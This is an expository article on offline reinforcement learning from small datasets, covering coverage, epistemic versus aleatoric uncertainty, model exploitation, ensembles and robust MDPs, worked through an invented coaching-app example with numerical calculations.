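# Learning policies from small datasets: pessimism, risk-sensitivity and robustness when the environment is uncertain

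## Learning a policy from a dataset too small to determine the environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program chooses an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it chooses to collect more reward over time. Much of this learning happens in simulators, where a bad choice wastes only computing time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns without trial and error from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, and acts in the real environment only after training ends.

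The restriction to an existing dataset usually comes from the application. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. In these applications, the environment includes patients, users or students. Their biology or psychology is hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that experiments on them while it still knows little can harm them. Records of ordinary practice often exist, but there may be few of them. A small dataset is compatible with many environments, and a policy that is best in one may do badly in another.

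### Decision processes and datasets

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution for the first state, a transition model T(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition model gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

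A policy π assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Running the policy once produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The return varies by chance from run to run, so the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

With the transition model and the rewards in hand, finding that policy is a computing problem. Offline, the transition model is missing. What exists instead is a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them: a hospital's doctors, say, or last year's version of an app. (Older papers speak of "batch" reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues prefer "offline" because "batch" can also mean a chunk of data that an algorithm uses before fetching the next one.)

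Coverage is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it by C_π, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π would visit the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. A value of 1 means that the data distribution matches the one π would produce. An infinite value means that π would visit a pair that never occurs in the data distribution. Their bound on the error of an estimated return grows with √(C_π/n), where n is the number of records, so a policy with ten times the C_π needs ten times the data for the same guaranteed accuracy. A dataset that is ample for one policy can therefore be nearly useless for another.

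### Fifty messages and five phone calls

A small invented case makes this concrete. A coaching app tries to get its users to exercise. On a given day it can send a short message or have a coach telephone, and a success is a day on which the user then exercises. "Exercised" and "did not exercise" are the two possible next states, with rewards 1 and 0, so an action's success rate is a transition probability and the unknown part of the transition model is just two numbers. The app has this log:

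| Action | Occasions | Users | Successes | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | 50 | 10 | 30 | Beta(31, 21) | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Phone call | 5 | 1 | 4 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 |

The behaviour policy called on 5 of 55 occasions and messaged on the other 50. The coverage coefficient is therefore 55/50, or 1.1, for the policy "always message" and 55/5, or 11, for "always call".

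The posterior column comes from Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, and the mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). For messages, thirty successes and twenty failures give Beta(31, 21), with mean 31/52. For calls, four successes and one failure give Beta(5, 2), with mean 5/7. The prior lowers the estimated call rate from the observed 0.80 to 0.71 and hardly changes the message rate. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count this as an advantage of the Bayesian approach, since it prevents a few data points from moving the estimate far from the truth.

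These data do not settle which action is better. Calls have the higher mean, but their interval is so wide that it contains the whole interval for messages. The posterior probability that calls have the higher rate is about 76%. If one more of the five calls had failed to lead to a run, the posterior for calls would be Beta(4, 3), with mean 0.57, and messages would have the higher mean.

A realistic app would be worse off because it would track more than one state. Suppose it recorded three yes-or-no facts about the user each day. That makes eight states and, with two actions, sixteen state-action pairs. Each pair needs a distribution over eight next states, so the transition model has 112 free probabilities, and there are still only 55 records. Only five of those records are calls, so at least three of the eight states have no record of a call. Because limited data cannot single out one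 transition model, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a random variable rather than as a single best estimate.

### Ignorance and chance

The app faces two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, the call rate might be 0.4 or 0.9, and more calls would show which. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in outcomes that remains even when the environment is fully known. If the call rate were known to be 0.7, three calls in ten would still fail. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2023) attributes the first kind to not knowing the MDP's transition and reward functions, and the second to the randomness of those functions.

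A posterior over models, meaning a probability distribution over transition models given a prior and the dataset, separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Under the Beta(5, 2) posterior, the variance of the outcome of one future call is about 0.204. Seven eighths of that is aleatoric, due to the randomness of a single call. For the share of successes in the next hundred calls, the aleatoric variance is a hundred times smaller, about 0.002, because good and bad luck average out. The epistemic variance remains about 0.026, or some 93% of the total, because all hundred calls share the same unknown success rate.

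So the kind of uncertainty that matters depends on how often the policy will run. Someone deciding on a single irreversible treatment has good reason to care about chance. A company about to make a hundred thousand phone calls should care mostly about being wrong. (With neural-network models an exact posterior is out of reach, and a common substitute is an ensemble, several models trained on the same data, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.)

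### Model exploitation

The training algorithm looks for the action with the highest estimated value, so an error that inflates an action's estimate makes the algorithm more likely to choose that action. Epistemic uncertainty would be less of a problem if the algorithm only reported its estimates.

Suppose the app had tried ten other kinds of contact, five times each, and that all of them work half the time. Each has a 19% chance of succeeding at least four times in five, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 87%. That one would have a posterior mean of at least 0.71, higher than the 0.60 for messages, so the app would adopt it as its new policy. If messages work 60% of the time, the switch would lose an average of one success in every ten contacts. Jiang and Xie describe the same failure, in which an algorithm that picks the highest estimated mean can settle on a poor action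 with few samples even when it has abundant data on a good one.

Using posterior means corrects for this kind of selection if the prior is right. The uniform prior would be right if true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in this case they are all 0.5. For an environment with thousands of unknown probabilities, it is hard to be confident that any prior is much better.

When the estimates come from a learned transition model, this failure is called model exploitation. The policy favours actions that do well because of the model's errors, and performs poorly in the real environment. Levine and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between two distributions. Supervised learning fits the model to the states and actions that the behaviour policy visited, but optimisation queries it at those the new policy would visit. Improving on past behaviour requires acting differently,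 so some mismatch is unavoidable. Methods that estimate the value of actions directly, without a transition model, have the same weakness. Rigter explains that some values will inevitably be too high, and a policy trained to maximise them will systematically find the largest errors.

A program that can keep interacting with the environment can correct these overestimates. It tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than predicted, and lowers its estimate. Online algorithms even inflate uncertain estimates deliberately, so that the program explores where it has little data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this backfires offline because nothing corrects the inflated values before deployment, so the learned policy confidently picks actions with little support in the data. *MOPO* (2020), an early method for offline learning with a neural-network model,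 is motivated by the same problem.

Long horizons make the problem worse. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that receives the correct action for every state in its dataset, a far easier task than the app's. Let ε be its error rate on states like those in the data, and H the number of steps. The best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead into unfamiliar states where further mistakes follow. If the learner can also obtain correct actions for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For a 30-day programme with a 1% error rate, the two bounds are 9 and 0.3 mistakes, ignoring a constant.

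Jiang and Xie's theoretical guarantee for an algorithm that takes its estimates at face value depends on the largest coverage coefficient among all the policies the algorithm could choose, since it might choose any of them. In the app, the largest coefficient is 11, for calls, and the guarantee depends on it even if messages are better. In longer problems, covering every policy well can be infeasible. If each sequence of actions leads to separate states, choosing between two actions each day for twenty days gives more than a million paths, and no dataset distribution can cover them all with a coefficient below the number of paths.

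### One unknown environment, or many users

So far we have treated the call success rate as one number. But all five calls went to the same user, which creates a second problem that is easy to confuse with the first.

In the first problem, there is one environment, but nobody knows which of the plausible ones it is. The second problem involves a population of users whose environments differ, and the policy has to work for users who are not in the log. The usual formal model for this second problem is a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a context, such as the user, that is drawn from a population.

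One way to tell the problems apart is to ask what additional data would help. Five hundred more calls to the same user would determine that user's success rate almost exactly. That would be enough if every user had the same rate, but if users differ, the app needs calls to other people.

Suppose that half of all users respond to calls 90% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. A user in the first group has about a one-in-three chance of responding to exactly four of five calls, so the app's log could easily have come from such a user. Yet calling everybody would succeed only 55% of the time, which is worse than messaging everybody at 60%. If messages work equally well on everyone, the best policy is to call the first group and message the second, which would succeed 75% of the time. The posterior Beta(5, 2) describes the one user who received calls. It is too narrow to describe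 users in general, and how much too narrow depends on the between-user variance, about which data from a single user provide no information.

The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve a distribution over MDPs and a program that does not know which one it faces. In the first, the distribution represents uncertainty about the environment, and enough data would shrink it to a point. In the second, it describes real variation between environments, and it stays wide however many users the log contains. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes this distinction. It assumes a single true MDP and uses the epistemic POMDP, the decision problem of an agent that does not know which plausible environment it is in and can learn this by acting. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains across many MDPs, addresses a different situation,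 and its methods would need modification to apply here.

Differences between people also make it harder to distinguish ignorance from chance. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a minority. The bad outcomes look like aleatoric risk to someone choosing one treatment for everybody, but part of that risk is epistemic for a doctor who can watch how one patient responds, and the first week of treatment may resolve it.

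### Four responses and their origins

The literature contains four main approaches to choosing a policy for a single unknown environment. The first is to solve a robust MDP, which means fixing an uncertainty set, the set of transition models treated as compatible with the data, and choosing the policy whose worst expected return across that set is highest. The second, known as pessimism or conservatism, is to lower the estimated value of states and actions on which there are few data. The third is to apply a risk measure to a policy's returns across the plausible models, such as value at risk (VaR), a low quantile like the 5th percentile, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction. The fourth is to choose an adaptive policy that does well on average over the posterior and changes its behaviour as it learns from outcomes after deployment which environment it is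 in.

These responses can disagree even in the app example. With the two 95% intervals as the uncertainty set, the worst-case value is 0.46 for messages and 0.36 for calls, so a worst-case rule selects messages. Averaging over the posterior instead gives 0.60 for messages and 0.71 for calls, which favors calls.

The worst-case approach is old. MDPs date back to Bellman in 1957 and Howard in 1960, and by 1973 Satia and Lave were studying MDPs whose transition probabilities are not known precisely. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, the decisive step came in 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended value iteration, a standard way of solving MDPs, to the worst case. Their method assumes that the uncertainty about each state-action pair is unrelated to the uncertainty about every other.

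Bayesian methods developed in parallel, with Bayesian Q-learning by Dearden and colleagues in 1998 and Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDPs in 2002. Researchers used them mainly to study exploration, or how a program still interacting with its environment should balance immediate reward against information it can use later. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also saw them as a remedy for model error, and judged the non-Bayesian alternatives of the time to be either very conservative or computationally infeasible.

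Deep offline methods, which use neural networks and can handle large state spaces, became a separate field around 2020. Rigter notes that earlier offline methods had no safeguards against exploitation, whereas preventing it is the central aim of the newer algorithms, most of which use some form of pessimism. That consensus has since weakened, and Lin and colleagues argue that existing methods are often too pessimistic, gaining robustness by giving up generalisation to situations outside the data.

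## Estimating what the data leave unknown

All four approaches start from an estimate of how uncertain the environment remains given the dataset. A robust MDP needs an uncertainty set, risk measures and adaptive policies need a posterior over models, and a penalty needs a measure of uncertainty for every state and action. If the states and actions fit in a table, all of these can be computed by counting the transitions in the data. With continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, hardly any state occurs twice, so the estimates usually come from ensembles of neural networks. It is much less clear how far to trust these estimates.

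### Counts, posteriors and bounds

For the coaching app, the posterior standard deviation is a natural measure of uncertainty. A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m has standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). This is √(0.596 × 0.404/53), or about 0.07, for messages, whose posterior is Beta(31, 21), and √(0.714 × 0.286/8), or about 0.16, for calls, whose posterior is Beta(5, 2). Each record adds one to a + b, so the standard deviation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records, and halving it takes about four times the data.

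With more than two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one parameter per next state, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that each observed transition adds one to the matching parameter. A table of counts therefore directly gives a posterior over models, with one Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair.

The prior can matter a lot here. Suppose that, in the eight-state version of the app, all five calls took place in the same state and led to the same next state. Under the uniform prior, Dirichlet(1, …, 1), the eight parameters act like eight imaginary records, and the estimated probability of that next state is 6/13, or 0.46. A prior with each parameter set to 1/8 acts like a single imaginary record and gives 5.125/6, or 0.85. Both priors treat the eight next states alike, and five calls are too few to determine which prior is better.

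Concentration bounds limit how far an observed frequency is likely to lie from the true probability, without requiring a prior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives the standard form, in which the total variation distance between the observed and true next-state distributions is at most c/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data, and total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

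For two outcomes, total variation is the difference between the observed and true success rates, and Hoeffding's inequality gives c = √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is 1.36 at δ = 0.05. The app's estimates are then 0.60 ± 0.19 for messages and 0.80 ± 0.61 for calls, so the interval for calls runs from 0.19 to 1. With eight next states, the corresponding bound after five records is 0.92, which rules out almost nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 430 records of that one state-action pair.

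The intervals from the posterior and from the bound also mean different things. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the prior. A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure that captures the truth in at least 95% of datasets, whatever the true environment is. Suppose that calls worked 999 times in 1,000. Five calls would nearly always bring five successes, and the credible interval would then run from 0.54 to 0.996, just missing the true rate. Fewer successes would only push it lower, so it would miss every time. If true rates really were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same interval would be right in 95% of cases. (Both calculations assume independent records.)

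If competent experts produced the data, their choices can provide information about the transitions beyond the observed counts. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) assumes that the rewards and a near-optimal expert policy are known. Its method draws transition models from the Dirichlet posterior and keeps only those in which any action the expert never took is worse, by at least a set margin, than the actions the expert took. This narrows the posterior even for state-action pairs with no data, and the resulting policies varied considerably less between datasets than policies computed from the posterior mean. But the filter discards the models in which an untried action would be better, so if the experts are wrong, the posterior narrows around their mistake.

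### From tables to ensembles

To estimate anything about a state that is absent from the data, a method has to assume that similar states behave similarly. Gaussian processes make this assumption explicit through a kernel, k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. In Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' formulas, a single record at x₁ reduces the variance at a new input x from k(x, x) to k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)²/(k(x₁, x₁) + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, an input that has correlation 0.9 with the recorded one has variance 0.26 afterwards, while an uncorrelated input stays at 1. The observed outcome does not appear in the formula, so as long as the kernel is fixed, a very surprising result reduces the variance by the same amount as an expected one.

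An ensemble makes the corresponding assumption implicitly, through its networks. Each member takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the next state and for the reward. Training minimises ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) over the records, where y is the observed value. The second term penalises errors, especially where the member predicted a small variance, and the first keeps the member from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The members train on largely the same records but start from different random weights. Their predictions are similar where records are dense, but elsewhere they depend on the starting weights and therefore differ.

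Treating the N members as equally probable models gives an approximate posterior, and the law of total variance then splits the variance of a prediction in two. The average of the members' σ² is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means μ is the epistemic part. Here is an invented example in which five members predict how many minutes a user will exercise tomorrow:

| Situation | Members' means | Each member's predicted SD | Largest predicted SD | SD of the means | Largest gap between means |
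| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many records, erratic behaviour | 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Few records | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 5 | 14.1 | 40 |

The epistemic part is 0.1% of the total variance in the first situation and 89% in the second. The last three columns show common measures of uncertainty, which disagree. The largest predicted standard deviation, which MOPO used, is four times higher in the first situation, which is erratic but well documented. This measure can detect epistemic uncertainty only if members happen to predict large variances where data are thin, and training does not encourage them to do so because the loss covers only recorded inputs.

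The spread of the means and the largest pairwise gap both identify the second situation. The gap is more sensitive than the spread to ensemble size and to a single outlying member. For draws from a normal distribution, the gap averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 5.0 with a hundred, so a threshold tuned for one ensemble size does not carry over to another.

All three measures concern predicted states, but disagreement about a state may not affect the return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the estimated future return differs between members. This measure ignores disagreement about irrelevant details, but any error in the return estimates affects it.

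### Does disagreement track error?

The simplest check in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses two options, only one of which appears in the data. After training, the ensemble's members disagreed about ten times as much on the untried option as on the recorded one. They should disagree more there, but the data cannot determine how much more, because they contain nothing about the untried option. The spread there can only come from the architecture and the random starting weights. These are the ensemble's prior, though nobody chose them to express a belief about the environment.

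A harder test is whether disagreement is larger where predictions are worse. The same paper tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using a dataset from D4RL, a standard collection of offline benchmarks. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and the error accumulated over simulated trajectories was 0.80. On another HalfCheetah dataset, Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between prediction error and their reliability score, an "energy" explained below.

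These correlations are high, but each comes from a single dataset far larger than the app's 55 records. Fang and colleagues created their unfamiliar test cases by adding noise, and noisy inputs may be easier to flag than the plausible-looking states that a policy reaches when it exploits a model's errors. More importantly, correlation doesn't depend on scale, so both figures would be unchanged if every uncertainty estimate were ten times too small. Someone using disagreement as a penalty can compensate with a larger multiplier, but these results don't justify reading an ensemble's spread as a 95% interval.

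The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they share their data, architecture and training loss. Fang and colleagues built a one-dimensional environment in which, for actions near zero, the next state jumps from −1 to about 1 as the current state crosses −0.5. A standard network trained on squared error fits a smooth curve through the jump and predicts intermediate values that never occur there. Other networks trained the same way would presumably fit much the same curve, so they would disagree little near the jump, where their errors are large.

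Something similar could happen in the app if half the users exercised for an hour after a call and the other half did not exercise at all. Every member would predict thirty minutes. A Gaussian member could widen its variance to cover both outcomes, but the difference between users would then count as chance in the law of total variance.

### Errors over long simulations

The errors discussed so far are one-step errors. To estimate a return, a transition model has to predict many steps, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%. The total error is about 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty, compared with 0.5 after fifty without the magnification. The inputs also drift away from the data as the error grows, so the one-step error is unlikely to stay at 0.01.

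The model's architecture can make a large difference to its long-range predictions. In 200 simulated trajectories of HalfCheetah, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* found that the states predicted by ordinary networks grew without limit, starting after about ten steps. With layer normalisation, the predicted states stayed bounded, because it rescales a network's internal features to a fixed overall size. If the vector of k features always has length √k and the output weights have norm ‖W‖, one step can change the predicted state by at most √k‖W‖, and H steps by at most H times that, so growth is at worst linear. This limits how far the predicted state can move, which is weaker than limiting its error, since a simulated runner can stay within a normal range of joint angles and still be in the wrong place.

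The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, also ends a simulated trajectory when the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This cut-off adapts to each dataset, but it has the weakness described above, because it cannot trigger where the members agree on a wrong prediction.

Another choice is whether to keep one ensemble member for a whole trajectory, as NEUBAY does, or to draw a new one at every step, as methods modelled on MBPO (an online algorithm from 2019) do. This choice changes how much uncertainty the simulation includes. The app's next hundred calls, for instance, all share one unknown success rate. Drawing that rate once from the posterior correctly gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the share of successes. Drawing a new rate for each call gives only 0.05, because high and low draws cancel out.

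### Two attempts at better posteriors

MC-ETM, the method of Fang and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian prediction with an energy function E(s, a, s′) that scores each candidate next state. The probability of s′ is proportional to exp(−E), so the model can give two separate outcomes low energy and the states between them high energy, and does not have to predict the average. Training contrasts each real next state with twenty fakes. Fakes made of random noise are too easy to recognise, so MC-ETM compresses real next states to five or ten numbers, perturbs those numbers, and expands them into fakes that look nearly right. To make a prediction, it starts from a guess and moves step by step towards lower energy. If even the best candidate has high energy, the state and action are probably unlike anything in the data, and the simulation stops.

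This mostly improved one-step predictions. With training data from a random policy in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and test data from a partly trained one, MC-ETM's mean error was 0.078, against 0.189 for a standard network. On the same test in Walker2d, a two-legged walker, MC-ETM did worse, with an error of 1.76 against 1.46 for the standard network and 1.08 for an energy model with ordinary fakes. That exception matters because offline learning needs a model to predict what a better policy will encounter from the records of a poor one.

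Policies trained with MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on twelve D4RL datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. This is only slightly above the 80.0 scored by the best earlier method in the comparison. On one Hopper dataset, the energy and the ensemble both helped. The score fell from 107.0 to 93.5 without the energy cut-off, and to 69.3 without the penalty on ensemble disagreement.

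*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) keeps the Gaussian networks but weights them differently. Its method, PhyB, trains a large pool of models and repeatedly draws ten with equal probability. For a given state and action, it keeps the five of those ten that predict the lowest future value q, and weights them in proportion to exp(−q/λ), with λ = 0.33. If those five predict 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.8, the first gets 48% of the weight and the last 4%. The weighted average is then 10.19, compared with 10.4 under equal weights.

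PhyB is better understood as a cautious way of using an ensemble than as a better estimate of what the data leave unknown. The paper calls the result a posterior because the values depend on the dataset, but this seems a stretch, since Bayes' rule gives more weight to models that fit the records better, while PhyB gives more weight to models in which the policy does worse.

Its guarantee against overestimating returns also depends on the true transition model being in the ensemble. The bound contains the term 2δγ²R·d/(1 − γ)³, where δ is the probability that the true model is missing, d is the largest distance from the true model to the retained ones when it is missing, and R is the largest possible reward. With the common discount factor γ = 0.99, this term is about two million times δ·d·R, while two returns can differ by at most 200R. The bound is therefore uninformative unless δ·d is below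 about one in ten thousand. According to the paper, the condition is easy to meet with good coverage and a large pool of models, but a small dataset does not provide good coverage.

The benchmark results are stronger than the theory. PhyB averaged 91.0 on eighteen D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the next best method. Replacing its weighted average with a single model from the cautious five lowered its score on all twelve datasets where the researchers tried it. On a currency-selling task with a randomly moving exchange rate, PhyB scored 101.6, within the margin of error of the 100.4 scored by a simpler method that uses no transition model. The researchers also varied how many models to draw and how many to keep, using three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. The best scores on all three came from drawing five models and keeping all five, a setting in which PhyB discards no optimistic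 models.

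## Optimising for the worst plausible model

PhyB gives extra weight to the models in which a policy does badly. A robust MDP gives all the weight to the worst one. With U for the uncertainty set, the task is to find the policy π that achieves

max_π min_{T ∈ U} J(π, T),

where J(π, T) is the expected return of π when T is the true transition model. If U contains the truth, the minimum is a floor under the policy's expected return in the real environment. It is not a floor under the return of any single run.

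For the coaching app, the worst-case rule chose messages when the uncertainty set consisted of the 95% credible intervals. With 90% intervals, the lower ends are about 0.48 for messages and 0.42 for calls, so the rule still chooses messages. With 70% intervals, they are 0.53 and 0.54, so it chooses calls by a narrow margin.

### The robust Bellman equation

With one decision, finding the worst case means comparing two numbers. With many decisions, a policy's return depends on the transition probabilities in every state it reaches, and there are far too many combinations of policies and models to search. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), which both reached print in 2005, avoid that search by extending value iteration. Both assume what Iyengar calls rectangularity. The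 uncertainty set has a separate component U(s, a) for each state-action pair, and every way of picking one member from each component counts as a possible model. The literature treats the minimisation as the move of an opponent called nature, and rectangularity means that nature's choice for one state-action pair never restricts its choice for another.

The worst case then follows from a recursion that works backwards from later states to earlier ones:

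V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′)V(s′) ].

V(s) is the highest worst-case return available from state s. Without the inner minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which value iteration solves.

Rectangularity lets a single number V(s′) represent each next state, because nature can make the return from every next state as low as possible and separately choose how likely each of them is. If the worst model for one next state were incompatible with the worst model for another, nature would have to trade one against the other. The right value for a state would then depend on how the program got there, and the recursion would fail.

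As a one-step example, suppose a user will be active, wavering or lapsed tomorrow, and these states have values 10, 6 and 0. Both actions earn a reward of 1 today, and γ is 0.9. The uncertainty set for each action contains every distribution within a given total variation distance, or radius, of the estimate.

| | Message | Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated probabilities (active, wavering, lapsed) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
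| Radius | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Worst-case probabilities | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Value using the estimate | 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.40 | 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12 |
| Value in the worst case | 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32 |

With a radius of 0.20, nature can move 0.20 of the probability, and it does the most damage by moving it from the best next state to the worst. If the best state had a probability below 0.20, nature would take the rest from the second best. A call has the higher value under the estimated probabilities, but a message has the higher value in the worst case. V(s) is therefore the message's worst-case value, 5.95, which is used in the calculation for the day before.

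In the worst case, the call's expected next value falls by 0.20 × (10 − 0) = 2, the radius times the difference in value between the best and worst next states. The worst case therefore acts like a penalty on uncertainty, proportional to that difference. If all three next states had the same value, the penalty would be zero, however uncertain their probabilities were.

The extra computation is modest, since finding the worst-case transition probabilities requires little more than sorting the next states by value. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, which used a slightly different kind of uncertainty set, robust value iteration took a little under twice as long as ordinary value iteration.

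### Setting the radius from the number of records

The radii in the table were invented, but Iyengar derives radii from the data, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). Suppose a state-action pair has k possible next states and n records, with true next-state probabilities p and observed frequencies p̂. For large n, 2n·D(p‖p̂) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius for a given confidence level is therefore that distribution's quantile at that level, divided by 2n.

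With two outcomes, the 90% quantile is 2.71, so the radius is 0.027 for the app's fifty messages and 0.27 for its five calls. The lowest success rates in the two sets are 0.48 and 0.47, so messages rank slightly higher. The radius is proportional to 1/n, but KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two probabilities, so the range of success rates shrinks only as 1/√n.

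This set has a serious flaw when there are very few records, because D(p‖p̂) is infinite whenever p gives some probability to an outcome absent from the data. If all five calls had succeeded, the only success rate in the set would be 1, and the supposedly cautious policy would assume that calls never fail. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui offer a set based on the likelihood, which amounts to using D(p̂‖p) instead. With the same radius, that set would extend down to a success rate of 0.76. They also describe a version that adds prior counts to the observed ones.

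Confidence in the whole model is usually lower than confidence in each state-action pair, because all the sets must contain the truth at once. In the version of the app with sixteen state-action pairs, sixteen independent 90% sets would all contain the truth only 19% of the time. For 90% confidence in the whole model, each set needs a level of about 99.3%, and therefore a larger radius.

Iyengar tested the approach on random problems of deciding when to stop a process. One had 100 states, ten steps and a simulated history of a million transitions. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's in the estimated model, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. Both figures come from models inside the uncertainty set. Iyengar did not report which policy did better in the true process, although he had generated it himself.

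### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Rectangularity makes the calculation possible by allowing implausible models. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour.

A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of blue and green balls. A rectangular set lets nature choose a different mix for each of the two stages. In the first stage, nature can choose a mix with no blue balls, so the chance that the ball is not green is 1/3. In the second, it can choose a mix with 60 blue balls, so the chance that a non-green ball is red is also 1/3. The worst-case value of the bet is then 1/9, a third of its true value, even though no single urn could have both mixes.

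The same thing happens without any logical contradiction when many separate estimates have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the app had made five calls in each of its eight states, with four successes in each state, and that users spend equal time in each state regardless of what the app does. Each success rate has a posterior mean of 0.71 and a 5th percentile of 0.42. The rectangular worst case sets all eight rates to 0.42, so their average is also 0.42. If the rates are independent, the probability that all of them are that low is about four in a hundred billion. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel, so the 5th percentile of the average is about 0.62. The gap between this percentile and the rectangular worst case widens as the number of states grows.

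Rectangularity also lets nature change the probabilities each time the program returns to the same state. This can be realistic, as in Iyengar's example of a road network, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction. But it is too pessimistic for an environment that is fixed but unknown. Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer a fixed model on statistical grounds, but find the resulting problem hard to solve, so they solve the changing version as a cautious approximation. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines how the two formulations are connected.

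Iyengar proves that for a stationary policy, which treats a state the same way on every visit, the fixed and changing versions have the same worst case over an infinite discounted horizon. This answers the objection about repeated visits, but not the problem with the urn or the eight success rates, where the incompatible choices belong to different states. He also points out that a stationary policy is not the best reply to a fixed model, because a policy that remembers earlier outcomes could learn which model it is facing.

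### Estimation error and a changed environment

So far the uncertainty set has described epistemic uncertainty about the environment that produced the data, so it should shrink as the data accumulate. People also use uncertainty sets to guard against change between training and deployment. If the app's log comes from summer and the app will run in winter, no number of summer records will show how much less people exercise in the cold. The size of this set has to come from a judgement about how much could change, and it should stay the same however long the log is. (A worst case over groups of users has the same mathematical form, but it protects against differences between people.)

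Distributionally robust offline learning seeks a policy that does well in every environment within a fixed distance σ of the one that produced the data, using only a finite dataset from that environment. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this requires caution about the estimated model and, separately, about how far the deployment environment may differ from it.

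The app shows why one kind of caution can't replace the other. Suppose winter could lower either success rate by up to 0.10.

| Caution about | Messages | Calls | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter only (observed rate minus 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.70 | Call |
| Estimation only (lower end of the 90% interval) | 0.48 | 0.42 | Message |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.32 | Message |
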